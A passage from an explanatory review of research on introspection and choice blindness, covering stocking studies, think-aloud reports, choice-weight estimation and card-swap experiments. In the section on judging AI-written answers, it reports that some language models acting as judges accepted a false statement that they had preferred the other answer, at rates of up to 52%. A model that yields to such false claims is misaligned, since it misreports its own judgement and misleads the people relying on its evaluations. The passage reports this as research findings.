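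MacCoun describes conflicting results from researchers who later measured accuracy person by person. Peter Wright and Peter Rip had 140 high-school students and their parents rank hypothetical colleges. Each person then said how desirable he or she had found each feature and estimated the other family members' answers. People described their own rankings more accurately than their relatives did, even though the relatives had known them for years and had ranked the same colleges. But Weiss and Brown found less accurate self-knowledge when they had women record their mood every day for two months, along with the weather, the day of the week and other possible influences. The women's opinions about what affected their mood differed greatly from what the records showed and were almost identical to those of a group of outsiders.

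Researchers also disputed whether remembering a judgement helps people explain it. Peter White asked participants to rate how much they liked 32 fictitious people and to report what had influenced them, either straight after each judgement or a week later. He found that the immediate reports were more accurate for some traits, but that the difference vanished when he averaged across participants, as Nisbett and Bellows had. *A constructive replication of White's alleged refutation of Nisbett and Wilson* (1987) reanalysed his data and found no evidence that memory of the process had improved the reports. In *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know*, Johansson (2006) writes that the empirical debate soon stalled, with so many layers of inconclusiveness that nearly everyone involved was confused.

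### Whether the shoppers were wrong

In the stocking study, the layout of the table affected which pair people chose, but it may have done so through a step that they could have reported. Ben Newell and David Shanks, in *Unconscious Influences on Decision Making* (2014), question whether position was the immediate cause of the choice. Suppose a shopper looks at the pairs from left to right and switches to a new pair whenever it seems at least as good as the best so far. Since the pairs are identical, she ends up with the one on the right. She decided by comparing quality and applying a rule for ties, and position mattered only because it determined the order in which she looked. If an interviewer asks whether position influenced her, she can sincerely say no, and her answer is not obviously wrong as a description of how she decided.

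The sceptic can reply that no shopper is known to have mentioned a rule for ties either. If a shopper kept the last pair because it was no worse than the others, but says she chose it for its finer knit, she has still misdescribed her choice. Nisbett and Wilson did not ask shoppers what order they looked in or how they settled ties, so the results cannot show whether shoppers could have reported these things. The results do show that shoppers were unaware of something that affected their choices. A shopper who denies that position mattered will expect to make the same choice if the table is rearranged, and on average she would be wrong.

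*Telling Just What We Know* argues that sceptics confuse a decision process with its psychological causes, and that they also confuse introspection with other ways of reaching an answer, such as reasoning and recall. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers generally use "introspection" for a way of learning about mental states and processes that are still going on or have only just ended. Few people, it notes, would call it introspection if someone learned that she was angry by seeing her face in a mirror. On this usage, a shopper who answers by working out what usually makes stockings attractive is not introspecting, so her mistake is not evidence about how reliable introspection is.

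Sceptics can accept most of this, because they also claim that people who explain their choices are reasoning instead of introspecting. The objection allows for a reliable kind of introspection, but one too narrow to support what most people say about why they chose a house last year. To learn whether introspection helps with such questions, researchers need to know what people can observe while deciding and how much of it they can report afterwards.

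### Thinking aloud and explaining afterwards

Someone multiplying 17 by 45 in her head can report an intermediate result, such as 315, but if she adds 3 and 4, she can report only the answer. *Verbal Reports as Data* (Ericsson and Simon, 1980) attributes the difference to short-term memory, the small store that holds whatever a person is attending to. Multiplication leaves intermediate results there, while people retrieve the sum of two digits from long-term memory in one step.

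On their model, people can report what they are attending to, and for a short time what they have just attended to. Some of this information passes into long-term memory, where they may later find it, miss it, or confuse it with something similar. They cannot report information they did not attend to, though they can infer it. Practice also reduces what people can report, because the steps of a familiar task stop passing through short-term memory.

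Thinking aloud means putting into words whatever one is attending to at that moment. Ericsson and Simon hold that this may slow a person down slightly, especially if she has to translate images into words, but does not change the course of her thinking. Asking her to explain herself, however, requires her to look for connections that she was not attending to. This can change her thinking if she is asked during the task, and lead her to theorise if she is asked afterwards.

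The model therefore predicts accurate reports when people think aloud or recall a single short episode immediately afterwards. It predicts poor reports when a researcher asks for motives, for a general summary after many trials, or for what the person would have done in other circumstances. The wording of the question also matters. A person who is asked whether she used a particular subgoal in solving a puzzle can say yes without remembering anything. If she names the right subgoal unprompted while describing her attempt, that is much stronger evidence that she used it.

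Ericsson and Simon cite studies in which people's reports closely matched their behaviour. Dulany and O'Connell had people state a rule and then sort a card. On all but 11 of 34,408 trials, people put the card where they had said they would. In a conditioning experiment by DeNike, people wrote down their thoughts during the task, and their behaviour changed on the same trial in which they first wrote a correct hypothesis about what the experimenter was rewarding. Ericsson and Simon also point to a neglected detail in Maier's two-cord experiment. People who said the pendulum solution had come to them in a single step did not remember the hint, but everyone who described more than one step did.

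Ericsson and Simon find three faults with how the studies in Nisbett and Wilson's review obtained their reports. People could answer many of the questions, such as why they supposed they had taken more shock than average, without consulting their memory. The questions often came after the relevant information had left short-term memory. And some concerned information that had never been in memory, as when readers had to say how a story would have affected them without one of its passages. They conclude that their model would predict these poor reports.

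They also note that the model expects people to be able to report exactly what Nisbett and Wilson accept that people can know about their own minds, so the two sides disagree mainly about whether people are also aware of the processes themselves. A sceptic can accept every successful think-aloud transcript and still hold that it lists only the products of those processes.

Ericsson and Simon admit that nobody had measured what people attend to in the kinds of task that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed, so they could only speculate until someone did. MacCoun tried something close to this in an experiment where participants evaluated 32 people from lists of traits. He asked some participants to think aloud, told others to attend carefully to the task, and gave the rest no special instructions. The participants' reports showed a significant degree of accuracy, but thinking aloud made no significant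 difference to it.

### Working out how someone chose

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, avoid several of these difficulties by collecting enough choices from each person to work out how that person decides. They ran five studies. In those that tested self-knowledge, each participant made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films. A table described the options by nine attributes, such as a home's size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic, which varied from one choice to the next. The researchers told participants at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, but did not tell them they would have to report it.

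The textbook way to make such a choice is to give each attribute a weight, multiply it by the option's score on that attribute, and add the results. Suppose someone gives size a weight of 0.75 and kitchen quality 0.20, and ignores everything else. Home A scores 0.9 for size and 0.2 for its kitchen, so its value is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.20 × 0.2 = 0.715. Home B scores 0.5 and 1.0, which gives 0.575, so she will tend to choose A.

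People often simplify this calculation, and Morris and colleagues looked for three shortcuts. A person may base her choice on a single attribute. She may count several attributes but weight them equally. In the example, this would give A a total of 1.1 and B 1.5, reversing the choice. Or she may consider which home is better on each attribute but ignore by how much. Some of these shortcuts can be combined, so there are six possible methods, including the full calculation. Because the methods favour different homes in some of the 100 choices, the pattern of a person's choices is evidence of which method she used.

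People are not perfectly consistent, so the model treats the better option as more likely instead of certain. If V(A) and V(B) are the two values, the probability of choosing A is

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(V(A) − V(B)))),

where a larger β means that the person follows the values more consistently. For each method, the researchers estimated the weights that best explained the person's choices. They then calculated how probable each method was given those choices, with a built-in penalty for methods flexible enough to fit almost anything. To check the procedure, they ran it on artificial choosers whose methods they knew. It identified the right shortcuts for more than 80% of them, and the estimated weights matched the true ones almost perfectly. Among the real participants, only 40% used the full calculation, though earlier research had assumed that everybody did.

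After choosing, participants read a plain description of each shortcut and rated how well it matched what they had done. They also reported how much they had cared about each attribute, which ones they had cared about at all, and which one they had used most. Morris and colleagues scored participants by correlating each person's nine reported weights with the nine weights estimated from their choices, and by checking whether they had correctly identified their method.

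| | Homes, same choices for everyone | Homes, different choices for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants analysed | 237 | 251 | 235 |
| Average correlation between reported and estimated weights | .80 | .86 | .57 |
| The same, without people who used one attribute | .75 | .82 | .52 |
| Reported the right method | 35% | 36% | 47% |

Anyone who relied on a single attribute could score a perfect correlation by naming it. About half the participants in the home studies relied on one attribute, but only 15% did in the film study, where participants later had to watch the trailer of a film they had chosen. Excluding these people lowers the averages only a little. The results were also similar when the researchers excluded attributes that a participant claimed to have ignored, so the high scores did not come merely from people knowing what they had ignored.

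Participants were less accurate at reporting how they had combined the attributes. They clearly did better than chance, which would have identified the right method about 17% of the time, but most still got at least one shortcut wrong. People seem to know which attributes mattered to them better than they know how they combined them, which is roughly what we would expect from Nisbett and Wilson's distinction between products and processes.

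Participants' accuracy about weights surprised specialists. Morris and colleagues described the home studies to 147 decision scientists who had not heard of the task and asked them to predict the results. On average they predicted a correlation of .44. Only three predicted .80, and none predicted a higher figure. Senior faculty were less accurate than graduate students, with an average prediction of .32. The experts also predicted that 36% of participants would report the right method, which was almost exactly correct.

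### Observers who saw every choice

High accuracy alone does not refute the sceptic, so Morris and colleagues recruited new participants as observers and paired each with an earlier participant. The observer saw all 100 pairs of options, learned which option the earlier participant had chosen from each, and pressed the same button. Observers then answered the same questions about how that person had decided and, unlike the original participants, earned a bonus for accuracy. This test is stricter than Nisbett and Bellows's because the observers had a full record of one person's choices as well as general beliefs about how people choose.

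The original participants were still more accurate. For homes, their reported weights correlated with the estimated ones at .80 on average, compared with about .63 for the observers. For films, the figures were .57 and about .32. The participants' reports accounted for twice as much of the variation in the estimated weights as the observers' did for homes, and five times as much for films. Participants also identified the right method more often, but by a smaller margin, and on one measure the difference for films was not statistically reliable.

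So for choices like these, the premise that outsiders do as well as participants is false. Participants must have relied on more than shared beliefs and seeing what they chose, because the observers had both. Morris and colleagues think introspection is the likely source of the advantage, but they do not claim to have proved it. The observers also did fairly well, so some of the participants' accuracy could have come from inference.

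The advantage could also come from private knowledge, as when someone who has always hated small flats reports giving size a lot of weight. Morris and colleagues argue that if it did, people with more experience of choosing homes or films should have been more accurate, and observers should have done better when they were similar to their partners in age, race and background. They found neither pattern. This evidence is indirect, however, because two people of the same age and background can believe quite different things about themselves.

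Ericsson and Simon point out another possibility. People asked how they did a task may redo some examples in their heads and infer a general procedure. A participant could imagine two homes again and notice which one appealed to her, which an observer could not do for her. She would be learning about her current preference, which may well count as introspection, but she would not be remembering how she made the original choices.

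A sceptic might also say that many participants were following a rule they had consciously adopted, such as always taking the bigger home. Nisbett and Wilson never denied that people know their own plans. Beauvois and Cambon (1997) offered a related explanation in a follow-up to Nisbett and Bellows's experiment, after participants in a memorisation condition accurately reported what had influenced their judgements. They concluded that these participants had probably based their judgements on causal theories in the first place, so the same theories produced accurate reports. Morris and colleagues accept that a long series of low-stakes choices may have encouraged simple strategies that are easy to notice. But participants who weighed several attributes were also accurate, and a sceptic who called all their weights "plans" would concede much of what Nisbett and Wilson's critics wanted to show.

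### Influences outside the table

Participants in these studies knew what might influence them because the nine attributes were listed in front of them. Most choices do not come with such a list. Morris and colleagues think it plausible that people are less aware of attributes presented less explicitly, and that in choices about other people they may not want to know, or admit, that a social bias affected them. The studies also provide little evidence about finer details of how people choose, such as how the brain accumulates evidence before settling on an option.

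The 2025 results also don't test the kind of influence that the stocking shoppers missed. The researchers shuffled which home appeared on which side and excluded anyone who chose the same side more than 80% of the time. These are sensible precautions for estimating weights, but they would have removed a strong effect of position from the data, so the results can't show whether participants would have reported one. The 2025 results and the stocking result can both be true, because a shopper might know exactly how much she cares about softness, colour and price and still not know that the layout of the table settled a close decision.

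Morris and colleagues suggest bringing the two together in an experiment that uses a subtle visual cue to change how people weigh the attributes, in a way nobody would guess, and then tests whether they report the change. If they did, general beliefs could hardly explain it. Researchers could also guide people's attention inward while they choose and test whether their reports improve, much as interviewers have helped people notice that an experimenter had swapped their choice. In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), Dillon Plunkett, Adam Morris and colleagues have already adapted the basic method to language models, comparing the weights in a model's reports with those inferred from its choices.

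Accuracy also varied widely between people. Some participants described their choices almost perfectly, and others did worse than chance. Part of this variation may be measurement error, since each person's score rests on only nine attributes and nobody has yet tested whether the same people do well a second time. None of the traits that Morris and colleagues examined reliably predicted accuracy, including attention, reasoning ability, experience with the kind of choice, and people's own ratings of how much they reflect on themselves and understand their thoughts.

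## Choice blindness experiments

Nisbett and Wilson could show that a shopper was wrong about why she picked a pair of stockings only if they knew what had really influenced her, and critics could dispute whether they did. Morris and colleagues had to estimate what mattered to each person from a long series of choices. A group at Lund University in Sweden found a method that didn't require knowing the true cause. They let people choose between two things, secretly gave them the one they had turned down, and asked why they had chosen it. Nothing could have led a person to choose that item, because she hadn't chosen it.

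Johansson (2006) points out in his doctoral thesis, *Choice Blindness*, that with only two options the experimenter can always be certain that people wanted the opposite of what they got. "Wanted" may be too strong for someone who liked both equally, but the experimenter still knows which one she picked. Unlike the stocking study, the method also works on individual answers, because the experimenter knows that a particular person is defending a choice she did not make. The Lund group coined the term "choice blindness" for people's failure to report that the option presented as their choice is not the one they chose.

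### The card trick

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome in a simple decision*, showed each of 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces. Participants pointed at the face they found more attractive. The experimenter laid the photographs face down and slid the chosen one across the table for the participant to pick up. For six of the pairs, he then asked participants to explain their choice while they looked at the picture. They knew that they would sometimes have to give reasons, but not when.

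Three of these six were manipulated trials, in which the experimenter secretly switched the faces. He had hidden a second card showing the other face behind each visible photograph. He slid the hidden card across and covered the visible one with the sleeve of his moving arm, a technique the researchers had learned from a magician. The participant lost sight of the faces for about two seconds, then picked up a picture of the woman they had rejected.

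Some participants had two seconds to look at each pair, others had five, and the rest could take as long as they liked. The researchers also varied how alike the swapped faces were. On a scale from 1 (very dissimilar) to 10 (very similar), independent raters had given the more similar set of pairs an average of 5.7 and the less similar set 3.4.

The researchers analysed 354 swaps, after excluding two people who saw through a clumsy performance of the trick. Participants reported 46 of the swaps (13%) at once, and no more than 27% even with unlimited time and dissimilar faces. People with unlimited time noticed more swaps than people with a time limit, but people given five seconds did no better than people given two, and the similarity of the faces made no difference. UCF's *Psych in Real Life*, an online textbook chapter, suggests that the extra time may have let people settle on particular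 features they liked, such as the earrings or the hair, and then notice when those were missing, but the experiment did not test this.

In an earlier version on a computer, the 18 participants missed 63% of the swaps, even though an eye tracker showed that they looked at the pictures both before and after choosing.

### What counts as noticing

Johansson and colleagues counted a swap as detected concurrently if the participant gave any sign during the trial that something had gone wrong, even without saying what. Afterwards they interviewed everyone, asking first what they thought of the experiment, then whether they had found anything odd, and then whether anything was strange about the pictures. Finally they explained the trick and asked whether the participant had noticed anything like it. Anyone who said yes could go through the pictures and pick out the ones the experimenter might have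 switched.

The researchers counted a correct pick as a retrospective detection even if the person had also wrongly picked other pictures, in case some participants had been reluctant to speak up. Even on this generous count, people detected no more than 26% of the swaps, so the later reports added at most about 13 percentage points. The first interview question alone would have added only one detection.

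Before revealing the trick, the researchers described a hypothetical experiment with secret swaps to participants who had voiced no suspicion. Of those who had missed every swap, 84% believed they would notice such a change. The researchers call this "choice blindness blindness".

These are percentages of swaps, and the percentage of people who notice at least one can be much higher. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) describes a computer version of the experiment in which 32 people in Singapore each faced five swaps. Participants immediately reported only 27 of the 160 swaps (17%), but 12 of the 32 people (38%) caught at least one. Another 12 mentioned the swaps when a questionnaire asked about problems with the task, though Taya and colleagues warn that some later reports may have been guesses. Nobody reported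 a swap during a trial without one.

Johansson and colleagues think that even their 26% is inflated, because a person who catches one swap starts looking for more. They also calculated detection rates that exclude all trials after a participant's first catch. These adjusted rates are lower, but they give less weight to observant people. Suppose half the participants notice all three of their swaps and the other half notice none, so the true detection rate is 50%. After the adjustment, each observant person contributes one trial and everyone else contributes three, so the rate falls to 25% even though nobody became more vigilant. Catching a swap also doesn't always make people more vigilant. In Singapore, 7 of the 12 people who caught one during the task missed a later one.

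Participants would probably have caught more swaps if they had been asked a more direct question, such as "Is this the face you chose?" Johansson and colleagues accept this, and have no doubt that most people would have spotted the swaps immediately if told to look for them. But they wanted to know what people notice when they have no reason to be suspicious. The low detection rates therefore don't show that participants were unable to tell the faces apart. Whether some noticed a swap and kept quiet is a separate question.

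### Explaining a choice one did not make

In the 2005 experiment, raters scored each explanation from 1 to 5 for emotion, detail and certainty, without knowing which ones defended a face the person had rejected. They found no difference between real and swapped choices on any of the three. The average scores were all between 3 and 4, so the explanations were not uniformly flat. After a swap, people were no more likely to be lost for words, and their answers were about as long as those for real choices. They questioned their own motives more often, but only in 5% of their explanations.

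In their 2006 analysis, Johansson and his co-authors looked harder for differences between explanations of real and swapped choices, using a new set of explanations from 80 people. In one condition, participants simply gave their reasons, averaging about 20 words. In the other, the experimenter nodded, smiled and asked "what more?" to keep them talking for up to a minute. Participants detected 27.5% of the swaps. After removing the detected swaps and some unusable recordings, the researchers compared 228 explanations of real choices with 163 of swapped ones.

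The researchers counted hedges such as "I think" and "perhaps", pauses, laughter, long words, and many other features of speech, including pronouns, because earlier research had found that liars refer to themselves less. Of more than 30 measures, two differed between explanations of real and swapped choices, and only in the longer explanations. Nouns made up 8.9% of the words about real choices and 7.8% of the words about swapped ones, while approving adjectives made up 4.7% and 3.7%. Neither difference appeared when the researchers checked the 2005 explanations, and neither remained significant after a standard correction for multiple comparisons. With 30 tests at the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce one or two such results on average.

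The researchers also used a computer method that places explanations with similar meanings close together in a space of meanings built from a million words of Swedish text. It gave much the same result.

The researchers admit that failing to find a difference does not prove that there is none. But they had predicted huge differences, and the same kind of word count revealed more than twenty differences between men's and women's explanations. The method could evidently detect differences in how people talk, but it might still miss the difference between a remembered reason and an invented one, which might not affect the words people use.

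The strongest evidence that people invented reasons comes from explanations that fit only the swapped-in face. Johansson considers the possibility that people shown a swapped face simply repeat their original reasons. A participant who cites nice eyes may be doing this, since both women have eyes. But one participant who had chosen a dark-haired woman claimed to have chosen the other woman out of a love of blondes. Others cited features, such as earrings, that only the rejected woman had, so those features cannot have attracted them to the face they originally chose. In the 2005 study, an explanation counted as "specific confabulation" only if all the raters agreed that it referred to something unique to the swapped-in face.

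Some explanations fitted only the face the participant had originally chosen. One man, holding a picture of a solemn woman, said he chose her because she smiled, which was his reason for choosing the original face.

Explanations of real choices can't be sorted in the same way. When a person is holding the photo she chose, a reason that fits it might be a memory or something she has just thought of, and her words alone don't show which.

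### Missing the swap and inventing a reason

People can miss the swap without inventing reasons, and vice versa. The man who praised the solemn woman's smile had apparently missed the swap, but he had not invented his reason. Someone who notices the swap and makes up a reason to be polite isn't confabulating, because he doesn't believe what he says.

Participants who miss the swap have failed to keep track of what they chose. Psychologists already knew that people overlook large changes in a scene if something hides the moment of change, and Johansson and colleagues consider explanations from that research. A participant may not have taken in enough detail about the faces, or may have forgotten her choice in the two seconds before she saw a face again. The new face may have replaced the old one in her memory. Or she may have remembered both and never compared them. The experiment was not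 designed to decide between these explanations. Under any of them, she could still have known exactly why she preferred a face when she pointed to it.

Invented reasons bear more directly on whether people know why they chose. If we take the results at face value, a participant who credits the earrings on a woman she rejected is sincerely giving a specific reason that played no part in her choice. She does not realise this, and the raters could not pick out explanations like hers by their tone or detail. People can therefore explain a choice fluently and confidently without drawing on whatever produced it, so fluency and confidence are poor evidence that an explanation is right. People also do not seem to routinely check their explanations against a memory of their reasons, because a participant who remembered choosing someone for her dark hair should have been startled to find herself praising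 a blonde.

Johansson and colleagues also mention a more radical reading. Because people explain real and swapped choices so similarly, perhaps they normally make up their reasons, and we need an argument for thinking they report them truthfully. The similarity does not establish this, because in both cases the participant is looking at a face and naming its attractive features. When she did choose that face, those features may well be the ones that attracted her, even if she is reading them off the picture instead of remembering them. In a reply to critics, the group claimed only that introspection about some decisions may sometimes be confabulatory, and said that the role of confabulation in explanations of real choices still had to be tested. The 2025 studies of homes and films suggest that confabulation does not account for all such explanations, since participants described their own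 choices more accurately than observers who had seen every one of those choices.

### Jam, tea and moral opinions

In a commentary published with Johansson's 2006 analysis, James Moore and Patrick Haggard objected that nobody cares deeply which of two strangers is prettier. They argued that in such an artificial situation, it is easier to make up a reason than to accept that one's action did not have the intended result. They thought that showing the same effect in decisions about moral issues would be a convincing answer.

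The Lund group first took the method to a supermarket in *Magic at the marketplace* (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2010). The researchers posed as consultants checking the quality of the shop's products and recruited 180 customers aged 16 to 80. Each customer compared two jams by taste and two teas by smell, then sampled the preferred one of each pair again and explained the choice. The jars had a lid at each end and a divider in the middle, with a different product in each half. For either the jams or the teas, the experimenter turned both jars upside down after the customer had sampled them, so the second sample came from the rejected product.

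Customers objected at once to about 14% of the swaps, almost the same rate as with faces. At the end, they claimed to have noticed another 6% or 7%. In a further 12% of cases, they remarked that the sample tasted or smelled different the second time, perhaps stronger or sweeter, without realising it was the other product. Counting all three groups, they detected about a third of the swaps. Even when the choice was between cinnamon-apple and grapefruit jam, or between mango tea and tea smelling of the aniseed drink Pernod, they caught at most a fifth of the swaps at once and fewer than half in total.

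Customers who missed a swap rated the products as just as easy to tell apart as customers did when there was no swap, with overall averages of 7.3 out of 10 for jam and 8.0 for tea. They were also equally confident in their choice, though some may have been unable to tell the products apart. Customers caught more swaps between the least similar products than between the most similar, whereas similarity had made no difference with faces.

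Hall and colleagues also tried to make the choice matter more by promising half the customers the product they chose as a gift. They expected these customers to pay closer attention and catch more swaps. The gift made no difference to detection for jam and lowered it from 46% to 20% for tea. Customers promised a gift may have been reluctant to complain about it, or some of the others may have claimed to notice swaps they had missed. A free packet of tea is also a weak test of what happens when people care about a decision.

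Studies of moral and political opinions come closer to the test that Moore and Haggard asked for. According to Wu's (2026) summary of this research in *Aligning to Illusions*, people immediately detect between a third and a half of the changes, and they defend reversed positions on contested issues. In the political study that UCF describes, researchers polled people before an election about left-wing and right-wing policies, secretly recorded the opposite of their answers, and asked them to explain the altered responses. Many people defended views they had just rejected.

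So Moore and Haggard were partly right. People catch far more changes to their opinions than to their choice of face or jam, but they still miss at least half. The explanations they give for the altered opinions are harder to interpret. Someone who has followed a political debate knows arguments for both sides, so when asked to explain an answer, she may argue for the policy without claiming that the argument persuaded her. This interpretation is less plausible when a participant says they chose a blonde woman for her hair.

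### Judging answers written by AI

Companies that build language models often pay people to compare pairs of answers, and use their preferences to train the models. Wu tested whether these judges would notice if someone reversed their preferences. Fifty people recruited online read questions that each had two AI-written answers, chose the better answer, and justified their choice on the next page. On four trials per person, that page showed the answer they had rejected, under a heading that labeled it as the one they had selected.

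Participants detected only 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 people missed all four of theirs. One had preferred an answer explaining that the name "morning star" passed to Lucifer from the planet Venus. After the swap, the page showed an answer saying that Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised it for its specific and accurate information. As with the faces, some justifications were based on the answer shown after the swap, others were based on the original choice, and the rest were only vague praise.

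The swaps were hard to catch because the second page showed one answer with no label, so participants had to remember which of two unfamiliar texts they had preferred. Many of the choices were probably also close calls, since participants agreed with the existing preference labels for these answers only 56% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Twenty of the 50 participants showed some awareness of the swaps, including nine who described them afterwards but had not objected to any at the time.

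Wu also tested fifteen language models as judges. Each chose an answer and gave reasons, then received a message calmly stating that it had preferred the other answer. Nine models accepted this false statement at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4% and 33%. But the models still had their choice and reasons in the conversation, while the human judges had no such record. When Wu had the models state their choice without reasons, four accepted the false statement significantly more often, including DeepSeek-R1, whose acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 52%. Six models still rejected the false statement almost every time. Stronger systems have since overtaken some of the models Wu tested, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, so these rates may not hold for newer ones. The rates are also a poor basis for comparing models with people, who would presumably catch far more swaps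 if they could reread what they had written.

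## Whether people notice the swap and keep quiet

When a participant in a choice-blindness experiment explains why she chose a picture she had rejected, she may have noticed the swap and said nothing, which psychologists call covert detection. Researchers usually conclude that she missed the swap, but nobody has asked her to report errors, and the experimenter has just asked her a question she can easily answer. If covert detection is common, many of the explanations the Lund group collected may have come from people who knew what they had chosen.

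An unreported swap has at least four possible explanations, each of which predicts different behaviour. The participant may not have noticed the swap, although she could have recalled her choice if she had thought to check. She may have forgotten her choice and so had nothing to compare the new picture with. She may have noticed and kept quiet, perhaps out of politeness or doubt, or because she thought the swap was part of the task. Or she may have noticed, decided that the other picture was just as good, and accepted it.

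| Explanation | When the picture appears | When someone later reveals that there were swaps | If reporting is easy or invited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not noticed | No conscious surprise | May work out which pairs were swapped | Reports more if she starts checking |
| Choice forgotten | No surprise | Cannot tell which pairs were swapped | Little change |
| Noticed but unsaid | Surprise | Identifies the swapped pairs | Reports many more |
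| Noticed and accepted | Surprise | Identifies them, but may now prefer the new picture | Reports somewhat more |

### Eight swaps and an eye tracker

The most direct evidence of covert detection comes from two experiments at the University of Tübingen, reported in *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025). In the first, 41 people looked at 30 pairs of colour photographs and chose the one in each pair that they thought had been rated more beautiful in a competition. On 16 trials, a photograph then appeared for five seconds and participants explained aloud why they had chosen it. On eight of these trials, it was the photograph they had turned down. An eye tracker measured their pupils before they spoke, because pupils widen when people are surprised.

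Afterwards, the experimenter asked participants whether they had noticed anything special, then revealed the swaps and asked those who had kept quiet why. Everyone then took a surprise memory test, in which they looked at a sheet showing all 30 pairs in a new order and marked the ones they thought had been swapped.

Participants reported 185 of the 328 swaps (56.4%) at once and later identified 277 (84.5%) on the sheet. They reported 92.1% at least once. On average, each person wrongly marked fewer than one pair, so they were not marking pairs at random. The gap between immediate reports and later identification was widest for the first swap, which 10 of the 41 people mentioned at the time and 31 identified later.

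Ten people never spoke up during the task but later identified an average of 6.7 of their eight swaps, about as many as everyone else. Nine of the ten said they had thought the swaps were part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for choosing the picture on the screen. One participant reacted to the first two swaps with audible surprise but still justified the displayed pictures. Grassi and colleagues looked for signs of detection in the explanations, and this person's contained none. Johansson and colleagues counted any sign during the trial, so they would presumably have recorded a detection.

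Another 23 people reported some swaps but not others. Thirteen people who had reported at least one swap explained why they stayed silent on other trials. Eleven of them had thought they pressed the wrong key, and seven had suspected an error in the experiment. One participant spoke up only at the sixth swap, saying that the same thing had seemed to happen before but that this time there was no doubt. For people like this, suspicion grew over several trials. Grassi and colleagues add the ten silent people to these 23 and estimate that up to 80% of participants noticed at least one swap without reporting it.

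The pupil recordings, usable for 35 people, support the same conclusion. Pupils widened more at swapped pictures than at pictures people had chosen, and by a similar amount whether or not the person reported the swap. Pupil size alone distinguished swapped from genuine trials 65.5% of the time, but it could not distinguish reported swaps from unreported ones.

In the second experiment, 23 people chose the more attractive of two women's faces in black and white, as in the Lund studies.

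| | Photographs | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Swaps | 328 | 184 |
| Reported at once | 56.4% | 59.8% |
| Identified afterwards | 84.5% | 43.5% |
| Reported at one time or the other | 92.1% | 71.7% |
| Never reported | 7.0% | 26.1% |
| Unreported swaps identified afterwards | 115 of 138 | 20 of 68 |

The last two rows leave out a few swaps that drew ambiguous remarks. People identified far fewer of the unreported face swaps, but the memory test was much harder with faces. Participants marked only 53% of the face swaps they had pointed out during the task, compared with 86.5% for photographs.

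Silent noticing could account for about half of the 68 unreported face swaps, according to a rough calculation that assumes people can't work out afterwards which swaps they missed. If participants had noticed all 68, and remembered them as well as the ones they pointed out, they would have marked about 36. If they had noticed none, and marked these pairs only as often as they wrongly marked genuine ones, they would have marked about 6. They marked 20, roughly halfway between the two.

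### How conclusive the evidence is

Grassi and colleagues call their evidence of covert detection conclusive, and it nearly is for the claim that some people notice swaps and don't mention them. Before anyone revealed the swaps in the photograph experiment, the experimenter asked participants whether they had noticed anything special, and 30 of the 41 described the swaps. Some of those 30 had never objected during the task, including one who said, "From time to time I was shown the wrong picture." Their answers can't be hindsight prompted by the debriefing, but they don't show how many swaps each person noticed, or when.

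The estimates for individual swaps depend on the memory test, given after the debriefing. A participant who had missed a swap could look at the pair, remember preferring one photograph and justifying the other, and conclude that someone had switched them. She would then be counted as having noticed the swap when it happened, though she had only just worked it out. Grassi and colleagues acknowledge that such inference may have influenced these answers.

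The pupil measurements avoid this problem because they came before the explanation. But interpreting them requires knowing how pupils respond to swaps that people miss. The photograph experiment provided only 16 usable recordings, from 11 people, of swaps that participants neither reported nor identified later. The average response to these was smaller than to the other swaps, but there were too few to tell whether it differed from the response to genuine choices. In the face experiment, contrary to Grassi and colleagues' prediction, pupils clearly widened even at the swaps that nobody reported or identified. Perhaps participants noticed these swaps and later forgot them, or pupils can respond to a mismatch that a person is unaware of.

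An earlier study of pupil dilation by Philip Pärnamets and members of the Lund group has not settled the matter. Grassi and colleagues report that it found pupils widened at unreported swaps, though less than at reported ones, and that Pärnamets and colleagues attributed this to mental effort without awareness. In a doctoral thesis from Lund, *The neurocognitive basis of confabulatory introspection*, Vogel (2024) says the same study found very little difference between unreported swaps and ordinary trials, and treats this as evidence against covert detection.

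The task in the photograph experiment also limits what we can conclude about self-knowledge. Participants were guessing which photograph other people had rated more highly, not saying which they liked. Someone shown the photograph they didn't choose may take it for the right answer and explain why people might have admired it. About half the participants had even been told whether their first five choices were right. The face experiment is a better guide to self-knowledge because it asked about participants' own preferences, and it provides weaker evidence that people noticed the swap and kept quiet.

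Grassi and colleagues accept that their findings may not fully apply to experiments that use sleight of hand. A participant who points at a card and then picks up what seems to be the same card has strong evidence that she chose it. If her memory disagrees, she may reasonably decide that her memory is wrong. In the original card experiment, an open question at the end revealed almost nothing new, whereas most people in Tübingen described the swaps when asked a similar one. Some of the original participants may have been too embarrassed to accuse the experimenter even then, but they were probably less likely than the Tübingen participants to notice a swap and keep quiet.

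### Trust in the experimenter

People who think an experimenter is careless should find it easier to believe that he has shown them the wrong picture. Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues tested this in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* (2025). They had 77 students choose between pairs of faces on a computer. After each choice, a face appeared with buttons for explaining the decision, such as "Eyes" or "Mouth". One button was labelled "I chose the other card", so participants could report a swap without speaking to anyone.

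The computer swapped the faces on trials 7, 10 and 14. For two-thirds of the students, a fake Windows error interrupted the session after trial 8, and they went to get help. An actor playing a researcher either fixed the problem confidently or admitted he didn't really know how. On the next swap, 44% of the students who had met the incompetent researcher reported it, compared with 11% who had met the competent one and 13% who had seen no error. By the last swap, the differences were no longer statistically reliable.

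In a second experiment, with 41 students, the actor posed as another participant in the waiting room and either praised or criticized the laboratory. A quarter of the students who heard the criticism reported the first swap, while none of those who heard the praise did. A third experiment, with 442 people online, varied only a welcome message about the researchers' experience. The message suggesting inexperience again led more people to report the first swap, and the effect again faded.

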